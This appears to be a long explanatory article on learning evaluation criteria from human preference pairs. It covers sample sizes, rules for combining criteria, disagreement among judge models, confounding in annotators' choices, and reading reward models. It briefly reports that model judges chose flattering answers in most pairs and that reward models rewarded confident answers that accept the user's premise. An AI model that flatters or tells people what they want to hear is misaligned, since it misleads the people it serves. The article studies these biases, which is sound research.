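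In their example, the last available question tests one feature and all the others test another. If 30 questions are drawn at random from 100, the last one has a 74% chance of never being asked. The optimal design gives it half of the draws. In general, the squared error of their method scales as d²/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons, so doubling the features quadruples the comparisons needed for the same error. With random draws, the error in the example instead grows with the number of available questions.

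Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the features are known, but the main reason to have a language model write criteria is to find them. A workable compromise is to collect some pairs, have the proposer write candidate criteria, and then look for new pairs on which the candidates disagree. The annotator's choice can't distinguish "prefers the shorter answer" from "prefers the answer that states its uncertainty" if both favour the same response, but it can if a short, overconfident answer is paired with a long one that states its uncertainty.

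Support Vector Rubrics uses a similar idea with its support pairs, which the system gets wrong or barely gets right. But Sun and colleagues pick them from thousands of labeled pairs, so this focuses the proposer on difficult pairs without saving any annotation. It also risks selecting pairs that are close for the system because people disagree about them, and the labels on those pairs are mostly noise. However one chooses the pairs for learning, the test pairs should be a random sample, since accuracy on deliberately difficult comparisons doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary ones.

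Asking several people about the same pair reduces noise but requires more annotations. Suppose each annotator has a 75% chance of choosing the response that most people favour. The majority of three annotators then picks that response 84% of the time. A criterion that agrees with the popular choice on 80% of pairs will match single annotators 65% of the time and majorities of three 71% of the time. With 30 pairs, using majority labels raises the criterion's chance of reaching the threshold of 20 matches from about 51% to 76%.

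That takes 90 judgements, and using them on 90 different pairs would work better. With a pass mark of 54 out of 90, a worthless criterion passes about 4% of the time and the sound one about 87% of the time. So when new pairs are easy to get, collecting more of them is usually better. Repeated judgements make sense when pairs are scarce or slow to read, such as pairs of long research reports, and a few repeats are always useful for estimating the agreement ceiling.

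The repeats don't have to be spread evenly either. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) works out how to divide a fixed budget among items of varying difficulty and model judges that differ in price and reliability, giving less weight to noisier scores. The goal there is to estimate each item's score accurately. Someone learning criteria might spend the money differently, because ten more opinions on an evenly split pair may only confirm that people disagree.

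## Is it the written criteria that decide, or the model applying them?

Counting how often a criterion is right assumes that the criterion alone determines a definite verdict on each pair. But a model applies the criterion, and another model may interpret it differently. Someone also has to decide what happens when two criteria favour different responses. Clifford and colleagues studied both problems and argue that a list of criteria is "not yet an executable decision rule".

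They treat the proposer, the judge and the combining rule as separate parts of a system. The combining rule is easy to overlook because most systems give a model the whole list of criteria and ask it which response is better.

### Three criteria and one pair

In an invented example, a user asks whether rice is safe to eat after five days in the fridge. Response A advises against eating it and explains that the answer depends on how quickly the rice was cooled. Response B tells the user in one cheerful sentence to throw it away.

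| Criterion | Accuracy on earlier pairs | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| States its uncertainty | 72% | A |
| Is shorter | 62% | B |
| Has a friendly tone | 60% | B |

A majority vote gives B by two to one. A priority vote follows the most accurate criterion that applies, so it gives A. The written criteria are the same in both cases, and nothing in them favours either rule.

One could try to settle this by weighting the criteria. If their errors are independent, the best weight for each is ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), which gives 0.94 for A and 0.49 + 0.41 = 0.90 for B, so A wins narrowly. If the first criterion's accuracy were 70% instead of 72%, its weight would be 0.85 and B would win, but a few dozen pairs can't distinguish those two accuracies. A model asked for an overall judgement could choose either, perhaps because of something not on the list, such as what it knows about rice.

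### Five ways to combine the same list

Clifford and colleagues compared rules for combining criteria on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They used 520 to 800 pairs for learning and 128 to 400 for testing, far more than a few dozen. They tested six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1) on each dataset, for 18 combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they generated criteria with Inverse Constitutional AI and built a list of 30 by repeatedly adding the criterion that most improved majority vote on the training pairs.

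The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with margins of error of about two to three points. ICAI+ is a revised way of writing the criteria, described below. LightGBM is a program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

| Combining rule | Original, training | Original, new pairs | ICAI+, training | ICAI+, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's overall judgement | 66.4 | 64.5 | 67.2 | 65.5 |
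| Majority vote | 69.5 | 60.7 | 70.2 | 64.6 |
| Priority vote | 65.2 | 60.1 | 67.6 | 62.5 |
| LightGBM | 68.8 | 61.3 | 70.4 | 64.6 |
| Decision tree | 63.2 | 58.0 | 67.2 | 62.3 |

With the original criteria, majority vote loses almost nine points on new pairs, partly because Clifford and colleagues chose the lists to suit that method. The overall judgement loses only two, but this is weak evidence that the criteria generalise, because a model that relies mostly on its own judgement and hardly uses the list can't overfit to it.

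On new pairs, the overall judgement and majority vote agreed 73.4% of the time. When they disagreed, exactly one of them matched the annotator, so their accuracies imply that the overall judgement was right in about 57% of disagreements and majority vote in the other 43%. Whatever the model added to the list of criteria helped a little.

The 73.4% figure reflects more than the combining rule. The prompts that Clifford and colleagues print include the user's request when the model makes an overall judgement, but appear to include only the two responses when the judge applies a single criterion. Majority vote also gives every tie to response A. Comparing majority vote with priority vote is cleaner because both start from the same verdicts. They agreed on 83.4% of pairs, so changing only the combining rule changed about one decision in six.

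Clifford and colleagues don't report how their models do without criteria, so we can't directly tell how much the list contributes to the overall judgement. There are some hints that it contributes little. On the AlpacaEval test pairs, GPT-4o matched 64.1% of choices with the original criteria and 68.0% with the revised ones. Without criteria, it matched 72.6% in experiments by Findeis and colleagues, who used different test pairs from the same collection.

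Two lists of criteria learned from PRISM also hint that the model's own judgment matters. DeepSeek's list begins with criteria about complete arguments, relationships and understanding the user's concern. GPT-4o-mini's includes detailed cleaning steps, cash-flow advice and not mentioning earlier recipe failures. When each model judged new pairs with its own list, DeepSeek matched 65.7% of the human choices and GPT-4o-mini matched 66.0%. Different lists can score equally well, but few conversations involve a failed recipe, so GPT-4o-mini was probably relying on its own idea of a good answer for most pairs.

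### Why a small tree can't count votes

Decision trees were the worst way to combine criteria in every column except one, even though they can express exceptions and priorities that a vote can't. A tree starts with one criterion's verdict, which determines which criterion to check next, and continues until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, labeled A or B.

Clifford and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If an odd number d of criteria all give a verdict, a decision tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves to always reproduce their majority vote.

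The path to a leaf that outputs A must check at least (d+1)/2 verdicts for A, because otherwise the unchecked verdicts could give B the majority. That leaves at most (d−1)/2 verdicts unchecked, so the leaf covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) of the possible patterns of verdicts. A wins in half of all patterns, which is 2^(d−1), so at least 2^(d−1) / 2^((d−1)/2) = 2^((d−1)/2) leaves must output A.

The minimum is only two leaves with three criteria, but 16,384 with 29, which is many times the number of training pairs. A priority vote over 30 criteria needs only 61 leaves, since the tree goes down the list and stops at the first criterion that applies. Researchers keep trees small so that they are readable and don't memorise the data. A small tree therefore ends up close to a priority vote, even if counting would work better. When both used ICAI+ criteria, the trees agreed with priority vote on 95.5%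 of new pairs, which fits this explanation well.

So the trees' low scores are weak evidence that exceptions and priorities don't matter. LightGBM is a better test because it adds together many small trees, which can approximate a count. It did about as well as majority vote. There may be no better rule than majority vote, or a few hundred pairs may be too few to find one.

### What ICAI+ changes

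The obvious remedy is to write better criteria. ICAI+ revises them in much the same spirit as CritiQ, but drops hopeless candidates early:

1. Set aside 100 training pairs.
2. Have the proposer write candidate criteria from sampled pairs, as in the original method.
3. Apply each candidate to the 100 pairs in turn. Drop it if it still covers almost none of them (under 2% or 4%, depending on the model) after the first 20 or 50. Also drop it if its accuracy is below 55% once it has given more than four verdicts.
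4. If its accuracy is between 55% and 65%, show the proposer some pairs it got wrong and some it got right. Ask for a version that corrects the first group without losing the second, and put the rewrite back among the candidates.
5. Stop when 50 criteria have survived, then choose 30 as before.

Four or five verdicts are little evidence for rejecting a criterion. A criterion that is right 65% of the time has a 24% chance of failing at its fifth verdict alone.

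The method still produced broader criteria. Averaged over the 18 combinations, each original criterion covered 17% of new pairs and each ICAI+ criterion 50%, so a list of 30 gives about 15 verdicts on a typical pair instead of five. The original criteria were also badly overfitted, with average accuracy on covered pairs falling from 72% in training to 60% on new pairs, compared with a fall from 66% to 62% for the ICAI+ criteria.

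Filtering and rewriting the criteria raised the majority vote's accuracy by about four points, nearly to that of the overall judgement. The two also agreed more often, on 78.4% of pairs. That helps anyone who wants to inspect a decision, because people can check a count of 15 verdicts but not a model's overall impression. Clifford and colleagues also tested whether the rewriting mattered or only the filtering. Votes were more accurate with rewritten criteria than with criteria that had passed the filter unchanged.

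But combining 15 verdicts is little more accurate than using one. If 15 criteria were each right 62% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 83% of the time, but it was right only 64.6% of the time. The criteria must largely make the same mistakes, or the annotators' choices must be too inconsistent to predict much better, and probably both are true.

The revised wording also leaves a lot for the judge to decide. One original criterion favours "more specific hashtags". A revised one favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity", and another favours complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". These are more sensible standards, but the judge has to decide when detail becomes excessive. If the judge doesn't see the user's request, it also has to guess whether the user wanted a short answer.

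### The same criterion, read by different models

To find out whether criteria mean the same thing to different models, Clifford and colleagues sampled ten original criteria and ten ICAI+ criteria from each model, then had all six models apply them. The table shows percentage agreement. The second column counts only cases in which both verdicts named a response.

| Comparison | Whether the criterion applies | Which response it favours |
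|---|---|---|
| One model, repeated runs | 87.0 | 80.5 |
| Two models, original criteria | 82.8 | 72.2 |
| Two models, ICAI+ criteria | 80.9 | 73.0 |

Clifford and colleagues emphasise the eight-point gap between a model's agreement with itself (80.5%) and the agreement between two models (72.2%), which they attribute to real differences in how models read the text. The first figure may be more surprising, because a single model contradicted itself on nearly a fifth of its verdicts even though the researchers had set it to give its most probable answer every time. A single model asked twice therefore disagrees with itself about 70% as often as two models disagree with each other.

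The averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with each other on 78% to 80% of verdicts about the original criteria, almost as often as a typical model agreed with itself. Pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, agreed on only 65% to 67%. The margin of error for a single pair is often ten points or more, but much of the disagreement seems to come from weaker models.

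ICAI+ barely changed any of this. Its rewriting step revises a criterion based on one judge's mistakes, so the new wording may suit that judge without being clearer to others.

A weak judge's verdicts may also depend little on the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, decide whether medical answers met criteria written by clinicians. They then reversed the meaning of each criterion and asked again. The verdict changed 16.8% of the time for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its reverse. For example, an answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "recommends against aspirin". Even so, the verdict should have changed much more often if the judge was applying the criteria.

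Stronger judges can read a principle carefully and still disagree about what it requires. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case about how lenders assess loans, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted an answer that said it had no access to the lenders' private algorithms. OpenAI's o3 rejected the same answer because it lacked an explicit warning that it wasn't financial advice.

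*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Five open models judged whether responses in real conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

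He and colleagues then rewrote some of the rules to reduce disagreement, whereas ICAI+ rewrites criteria to match human choices. They had a single judge read each rule in 12 ways borrowed from legal interpretation, such as narrowly or broadly, and looked for wording that gave the same verdict under all 12. For one rule, the measure of disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027 when "must discourage and oppose torture" became "must not promote or condone torture" (both versions also cover slavery and cruelty). Most people who checked the revision saw no substantial change in meaning. But a response unrelated to torture, such as a recipe, satisfies the second version and arguably not the first. It is easy to agree on a rule that almost every response satisfies, but such a rule is little help in choosing between two responses.

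### Judging one response at a time

*CriterAlign* also tests whether it is better to have the judge compare two responses on a criterion or score each one separately. The response pairs come from BigCodeReward, a collection of human preferences about programs, many of which produce something visible, such as a web page or a game. For each of 3,785 pairs, the judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, predicts whether the human preference was A, B or a tie.

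| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One overall comparison, no written criteria | 60.4 |
| Existing methods that score each response separately | 48.1 to 55.0 |
| Comparing the responses on each criterion, then an overall judgement | 61.8 |
| Complete CriterAlign | 66.3 |

Each method in the second row did worse than using no criteria. The best of them, Shen and colleagues' method, lowered Qwen's accuracy by 5.4 points here, although it had raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Chatbot Arena by 6.6 points.

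Accuracy stayed between 50.3% and 53.3% when a model's overall judgement replaced the weighted sum of scores, so the rule for combining scores wasn't the cause of the low accuracy. Accuracy rose above 60% only when the judge compared the two programs directly on each criterion. If two games both have working controls, a yes-or-no check gives them the same score, but a judge comparing them directly can still note that one is much nicer to play.

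Direct comparison makes another error, position bias, more likely. The judge favoured the first program in 44.4% of its verdicts on single criteria and the second in 31.5%, while people chose the two almost equally often. CriterAlign asks each question again with the programs in the opposite order and discards the verdict if it changes. According to the paper, this removed 34% of the verdicts, though its own totals give 26%. So on at least a quarter of these questions, the order of the programs mattered more than the criterion.

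Most of CriterAlign's advantage comes from a summary of what people care about but the judge tends to miss, which a model wrote from roughly 950 training pairs. Adding that summary to an overall comparison, with no separate criteria, raised accuracy from 60.4% to 64.4%. The summary also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of three judges from 14 points to under six, though their order stayed the same. The judges scored 46.5%, 57.7% and 60.4% with an overall comparison, and 60.7%, 63.7% and 66.3% with CriterAlign and the same model's summaries.

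The paper's main example is a good reason not to take verdicts on single criteria at face value. A user asks for a C++ program that prints Rule 30, a simple procedure that grows an irregular triangle from one cell. The overall comparison chose solution A for its simplicity, and CriterAlign chose solution B. The paper attributes B's win to its colours, edge handling and fixed width. But A's table of rules is wrong in three of its eight cases, so A prints a single diagonal line instead of the triangle. None of the reasons given for B's win mentions this error. One criterion counted in B's favour is whether the user can change the number of generations while the program is running, which neither program allows.

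### When the wording does decide

The strongest evidence that the written criteria decide comes from *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026). Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 graded security reports on invented cloud systems, using lists of yes-or-no checks. A report passed only if every answer was yes. The models agreed on 97.0% to 98.1% of checks, about as often as Sonnet agreed with itself on a second run.

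The judges differed so little that the results depended almost entirely on how the checks were written. Human-written checks passed 96% to 100% of the correct reports, depending on the judge. Opus-written checks passed 0% to 4%, mostly because they required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problems.

All three judges come from one company. The researchers had planted the flaws, so these questions had definite answers. When the same judges scored reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities and only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. The wording was again identical for all three, but it left the judges to decide what deserved a 5.

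Even with definite checks, the rule for combining their answers mattered a great deal. Allowing one "no" per report raised the share of correct reports that passed one model-written list from 5.6% to 69.4%. Requiring a "yes" on every check can reject many good reports because small errors add up. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good reports, and the errors are independent, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) pass all ten.

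Together with *CriterAlign*, this suggests a trade-off in learning criteria from preference pairs. Definite yes-or-no checks get the same answer from different judges, but often give two decent responses the same score. Comparisons of degree can separate those responses, but their results depend much more on which judge makes them.

Other tests of whether criteria work with a new judge gave results in between. *GrowLoop* developed its criteria with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. With these criteria, Gemini's judgments matched the experts' on 86.0% of responses, and Claude Opus 4.6's matched on 83.6% of the same responses. The two agreement rates were within a point of each other on the pass-or-fail safety standards and about four points apart on quality. In *EvoLM* (2026), a model learned to write criteria for a judge built on Qwen3-1.7B. On RewardBench2, its criteria beat those from an untrained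 writer by 22.7 points when Qwen3-8B applied them, but by only 3.4 when OLMo-3-7B did. The criteria were of some use to both judges, but how much they helped depended on the judge.

### What one can say without naming the judge

Readers can check some properties of a criteria set without a model to apply it. They can see, for example, that the list has a criterion for shorter answers, repeats one idea three times or omits safety. The list's origin, meaning the preference pairs it came from and the model that wrote it, doesn't depend on a judge either.

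A result such as "these criteria predict 66% of choices" depends on the list of criteria, the model applying them, the rule for combining its verdicts and the set of preference pairs. Changing any of these can change the figure. Even a single verdict, such as "this criterion favours response A", depends on how a model interprets the criterion, unless a word counter or similar tool can check it, as with "is under 100 words". A verdict on a vaguer criterion is nearly as independent of the choice of model if several unrelated models reach it with the responses in either order. However, those models may still share a misreading that the annotators would reject.

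The most informative test of the list as a whole would be to compare the accuracy of two or three different judge models with and without it. If they all improve by a similar amount, the written criteria are probably responsible. If only the model that helped write the list improves, the wording may convey little to other models.

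## Do the criteria record values or annotators' quirks?

Suppose an annotator compares 30 pairs of answers about bicycle repair and always picks the more thorough answer, which is also the longer one in every pair. "Prefers the more thorough answer" and "prefers the longer answer" both fit all 30 choices. Most people would endorse thoroughness as a standard and call a taste for length a quirk, but nobody can tell from these pairs which one the annotator has. Statisticians call this problem confounding, where two possible causes always occur together and their effects can't be separated.

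Confounding is harder to notice than overfitting because a held-out test doesn't reveal it. New pairs from the same source have the same overlap, so both criteria go on predicting well, and 3,000 such pairs are no more use than 30 for telling them apart. In practice, the choice depends on the proposer, which will probably write "thorough" because it sounds more like a reason. The wording then reflects the model's standard for a good answer rather than the annotator's.

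Only pairs in which the shorter answer is more thorough can show whether an annotator prefers thoroughness or length. Because choices are noisy, one such pair isn't enough. If the annotator follows their real standard 75% of the time, the majority choice across nine of these pairs matches that standard about 95% of the time. Ordinary data contain these pairs too, but sometimes very few. If one pair in ten is of this kind, a set of 30 has three on average and a 4% chance of having none.

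Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the general condition. To predict choices between new responses, every combination of features needs some chance of appearing in the data:

0 < P(z_A, z_B, x) < 1

Here z_A and z_B are the features of the two responses, and x is the features of the request. If two features are perfectly correlated, some combinations never appear, and no amount of data can separate the two features' effects. If the correlation is strong but not perfect, separating them takes a lot of data. In one of their examples, a model always answers work questions formally, so we can't tell from people's choices whether they would have liked an informal answer better.

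### Making pairs that differ in one way

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, deliberately built separating pairs. They asked a model to make responses longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, without changing anything else. Because rewriting itself leaves traces, they then had the model rewrite each result to undo the change, and compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

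In a sample of ordinary pairs from the data behind several popular reward models, the response with jargon won 54.4% of the time when only one response had any, and the response with list formatting won 65.5% of the time. On the purpose-built pairs, people's choices had a lower correlation with jargon than in this sample, and a substantially higher one with lists. Jargon's slight advantage in ordinary data may therefore come from something else that technical answers tend to have, while people do seem to like lists. Another explanation, from Bharadwaj and colleagues, is that people notice a feature more when nothing else differs.

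### Finding features that nobody suspected

To build such pairs, one must already suspect a feature. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for features without a list of suspects, in four steps:

1. Turn both responses into embeddings and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild this difference from 32 numbers, of which only about four may be nonzero for a typical pair. Each number tends to settle on one recognisable kind of difference, such as the use of emojis.
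3. Have a language model read five pairs with a high value for one of these numbers and describe what sets the responses apart. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop descriptions that don't match the numbers.
4. Estimate how each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

The human choices enter only at step 4, so the first three steps show which preferences a dataset could measure. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses come from 21 models and differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four answers expressing diverse values, so its responses differ in content. Criteria learned from the two datasets will therefore cover different qualities of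 responses, whatever the annotators believe.

The table shows some of the preferences the method found, measured as percentage-point changes in the chance of winning. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The Reddit data uses votes on comments in place of choices.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
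| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

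The same feature can have opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF.

The result on sustainability is probably due to confounding, although it looks like a value. About 75% of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves at the political centre or left, so they are unlikely to be hostile to the environment. Judging from the pairs, they seem to be rejecting answers that stray from the question, and in this dataset those answers often bring up sustainability. For example, someone asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and one answer tells them to rent or buy second-hand for the planet's sake. "Avoids mentioning sustainability" would predict new choices from the same source well, but it would be a very poor criterion for judging answers to someone asking how to cut a factory's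 emissions.

Holding length constant doesn't help here, because a regression adjusts only for the features included in it. Movva and colleagues say their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. In one check, they compared the features with the explanations some Community Alignment annotators gave for their choices, and 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random.

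Inverse Constitutional AI, run on the same data, missed the sustainability effect and Chatbot Arena users' preferences for heavy formatting and unsafe answers. It tended to produce broader statements, such as that people prefer direct and specific answers. A proposer asked to explain choices may favor respectable reasons. If so, a criteria set without quirks is poor evidence that the annotators have none. The sparse autoencoder doesn't have this bias, but it learns from whole datasets. The two Chatbot Arena releases alone contain roughly 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so the autoencoder can't replace a proposer when there are only thirty pairs. Its findings could still suggest quirks to test for in a small set.

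### Writing down what a reward model rewards

A reward model absorbs quirks along with everything else, and OpenAI researchers have tried to make them readable. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe ARGO, which trains a proposer to write criteria that make a judge imitate a reward model. The objective is to find the criteria set c that minimises

average of KL( p_RM , p_judge(c) )

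where p_RM is the probability the reward model gives to the first response being better, and p_judge(c) is the judge's probability with the criteria in its prompt. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the reward model puts the chance at 70%, a judge that agrees scores 0, a judge that says 50% scores 0.08, and a judge that says 99% scores 0.78. Xie and colleagues' rule of counting correct verdicts would treat 70% and 99% alike, but ARGO penalises the overconfident judge heavily.

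In each round of training, the proposer writes several criteria sets. A judge applies each set to the training pairs, and the set's score is the judge's agreement with the reward model. Reinforcement learning then makes the proposer more likely to write sets like the high-scoring ones, and a review of what worked and what didn't goes into its next prompt. In one run of about 1,000 steps, early sets had elaborate rules that capped a response's score for particular faults. Later sets dropped most of these rules and left the weighing to the judge, and the judge agreed with the reward model more often.

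ARGO is very different from learning from a few dozen pairs because it draws on whatever the reward model has learned. Sodhi and colleagues don't give the number of pairs they used, but they note that reward models learn from millions of human judgements.

They applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one on the choices of experts who know OpenAI's policies well. The general users' criteria begin with relevance, followed by concrete deliverables such as code, lists and names, which are "highly valued" even with minor inaccuracies. Accuracy comes fourth. The list also includes a preference for answers that accept the user's premise and sound confident. The experts' criteria rank accuracy second, penalise false claims to have done something (such as sending an email) and call for refusals of under 60 words.

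A user who doesn't notice an error will choose the same answer as a user who notices and doesn't mind, so these choices alone don't show that ordinary users care less about truth. Marking the errors and asking again could separate the two explanations. The comparison between the groups is also confounded. Sodhi and colleagues point out that the two groups saw different requests and responses, so the lists reflect those differences as well as differences in taste. Some of the experts' criteria may also be company policy they had learned.

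The post's appendix compares two sources of labels for general users' pairs. Criteria fitted to the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, and criteria fitted to the users' own choices reached about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues define accuracy as agreement with the reward model and give no other definition for this comparison. If that definition applies here, both lists of criteria were tested against the reward model's labels, but only the first was fitted to them, so the 12-point gap doesn't show which list would better predict a new user's choice.

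Their explanation is that the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices. That is plausible, but smoothing removes only the errors that cancel out. If most users lean towards confident answers, averaging over more users makes that leaning clearer.

Sometimes a criterion that looks like a quirk only reflects the question the raters were asked. Another reward model, trained on comparisons of how web pages look, ranked an attractive page with broken buttons above a plainer page. ARGO's criteria for it place layout and typography above whether the page works. The raters had judged aesthetics, so their choices are weak evidence of how much they value working buttons.

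### Criteria that describe nobody

All of this treats the annotators as if they shared one standard. In this invented example, three people disagree about what they want from an answer:

| | Lists | Warm tone | Cited sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | likes | likes | hates |
| Ben | likes | hates | likes |
| Carla | hates | likes | likes |

Suppose three people each like two of three features in an answer and dislike the third, and each dislikes a different one. On pairs that differ in only one feature, the answer with that feature wins two votes to one. A proposer reading the pooled choices could write three criteria, "uses lists", "has a warm tone" and "cites sources", each 67% accurate, though nobody in the group holds all three. If each person also minds the feature they dislike more than they enjoy the other two together, all three people would reject an answer that satisfies every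 criterion in favour of one that satisfies none.

The problem can be worse when the annotators write the requests themselves. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they get, while lay users ask simpler questions and want plainer answers. In the pooled data, jargon would seem to suit niche questions, when it actually suits experts. A lay user asking about a rare disease would then get an answer full of jargon. One remedy is to assign requests to annotators at random. Another is to record who each annotator is and learn separate preferences.

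In Community Alignment, one of the strongest preferences Movva and colleagues found is for lists over prose, but they estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. For annotators with plenty of data, they learned a personal weight for this feature from between 1 and 16 conversations. With 16, the AUC on each person's other conversations rose by only about 0.01. It rose faster when they learned from the conversations whose responses differed most on the feature. They did not personalize political features, because doing so might give people only the views they already hold.

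### Criteria for one person

*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* goes further and writes a whole criteria set for each person. It uses up to ten of the person's own recent texts, such as product reviews, instead of preference pairs. A proposer writes ten criteria, and the method keeps those that all of these texts satisfy. Reinforcement learning then rewards the proposer when the person's next real text meets the criteria better than AI imitations of it do. Part of the reward is

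Γ = product over imitations of σ( 20 × (S_person − S_imitation) )

where S is a text's average score on the criteria and σ is the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference into a probability. With five imitations that score the same as the real text, Γ is 0.03. If the real text leads each of them by 0.1, Γ rises to 0.53.

The table shows the percentage of texts that met every one of the person's criteria, with one version of the trained proposer.

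| Kind of text | Person's own | Best AI imitation | AI without the person's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1 | 90.5 | 27.2 |
| Reddit posts | 84.8 | 77.0 | 21.9 |
| News headlines | 83.2 | 81.4 | 33.1 |

The criteria easily distinguish the person from an AI that knows nothing about them, but barely from a well-trained imitator, and even that takes most of the ten texts. On Amazon reviews, the person's lead over the best imitator was 2.6 points with ten texts and 0.2 points with five. With two texts, the imitator scored higher.

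One reviewer's criteria include casual expressions such as "cool as heck" and loose, run-on sentences. A third criterion is closer to a value: the reviewer tends to judge films by entertainment, pacing and suitability for families, not by close analysis of the plot. The training probably encourages stylistic criteria, because criteria about odd habits earn much more reward than those about accuracy and relevance, which a good imitator can also meet. But a person may write run-on sentences and still prefer to read tidy ones. The researchers acknowledge that only the person can say what they prefer, and that the learned criteria are a proxy for that person's answer.

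### Can one strike out a quirk?

Written criteria are supposed to make quirks easy to delete, and *iRULER* (2026) gives this some support. Participants applied their own criteria to writing samples, found faults in the wording and fixed them. But they knew what they wanted, so they could tell when a criterion was wrong. A developer who finds "avoids mentioning sustainability" on a list learned from strangers' preferences has to check the pairs to see that it should be replaced with "answers the question asked".

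Deleting a line may also change very little. In the bicycle example, deleting "longer" leaves "more thorough", which gives the same verdicts on pairs of that kind. The judge has its own biases too. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as unguided judges, the models chose the flattering version of an answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. If a developer deletes a line about agreeing with the user, a judge like these may still reward agreement. An explicit criterion against flattery seems more likely to work, at least with a judge that follows written criteria over its own preferences, as GPT-4o did with the reversed labels.

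The evidence for correcting the data is better. Movva and colleagues swapped the recorded winner in up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs, choosing those in which one response most clearly refused an unsafe request and the other complied. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on the safety questions in RewardBench2, up from 8.9% (guessing would score 25%). Its scores on other subjects stayed within the margin of error. The same change moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points in Arena's rankings.

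The edit worked, but it is doubtful that it removed a quirk. Many of these users had asked for explicit stories and chose the response that supplied one, and they might well stand by that choice. The swapped labels record the researchers' standard rather than these annotators' preferences, though that standard may be better for a public product.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated quirk. Their reward models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with large improvements on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% on list formatting. The models had already favoured flattery less than people did, and lists about as much, so the extra pairs made them penalise both too heavily.

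There is less evidence about edits to the criteria themselves. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably removing an unwanted preference from a criteria set carries over to a model trained on it. They propose editing the criteria, training a model with the edited version, and checking both the targeted behaviour and any new faults.

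## Are the learned criteria the annotators' real reasons?

Editing a quirk out of a set of criteria assumes that the annotators responded to what the criterion describes, which may not be true. A language model can write a sensible explanation for a choice that someone made for another reason.

### Four tests

In an invented example, Dana compares pairs of answers to tax questions, and a proposer writes that she "prefers the answer that deals with her own situation".

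The easiest way to test a learned criterion is to check whether it predicts the annotator's choices on new pairs. If it does, that shows only that the criterion describes a regularity in her choices, not that it was her reason for making them.

A stricter test is whether the criterion still predicts the annotator's choices when the judge doesn't know which answer she chose. How far an answer deals with Dana's situation is partly a matter of opinion, and a model that knows which answer won can easily find more signs of it in that answer. If a judge that doesn't know the winner also finds more signs there, the property is in the text. Tests on held-out pairs usually hide the choices, but the criteria often begin as explanations that a model wrote after seeing which answer won.

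We can also change only this property of an answer, as with the padded leaflet, and see whether Dana's choice changes. If it does, the property is one of the causes. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery and jargon this way. The rewriting experiment in CoVal, a collection of criteria that people wrote themselves, is a partial version of the same test.

Lastly, one can ask Dana whether she endorses the criterion on reflection. If she says yes, she accepts it as a standard, but it may never have affected her choices.

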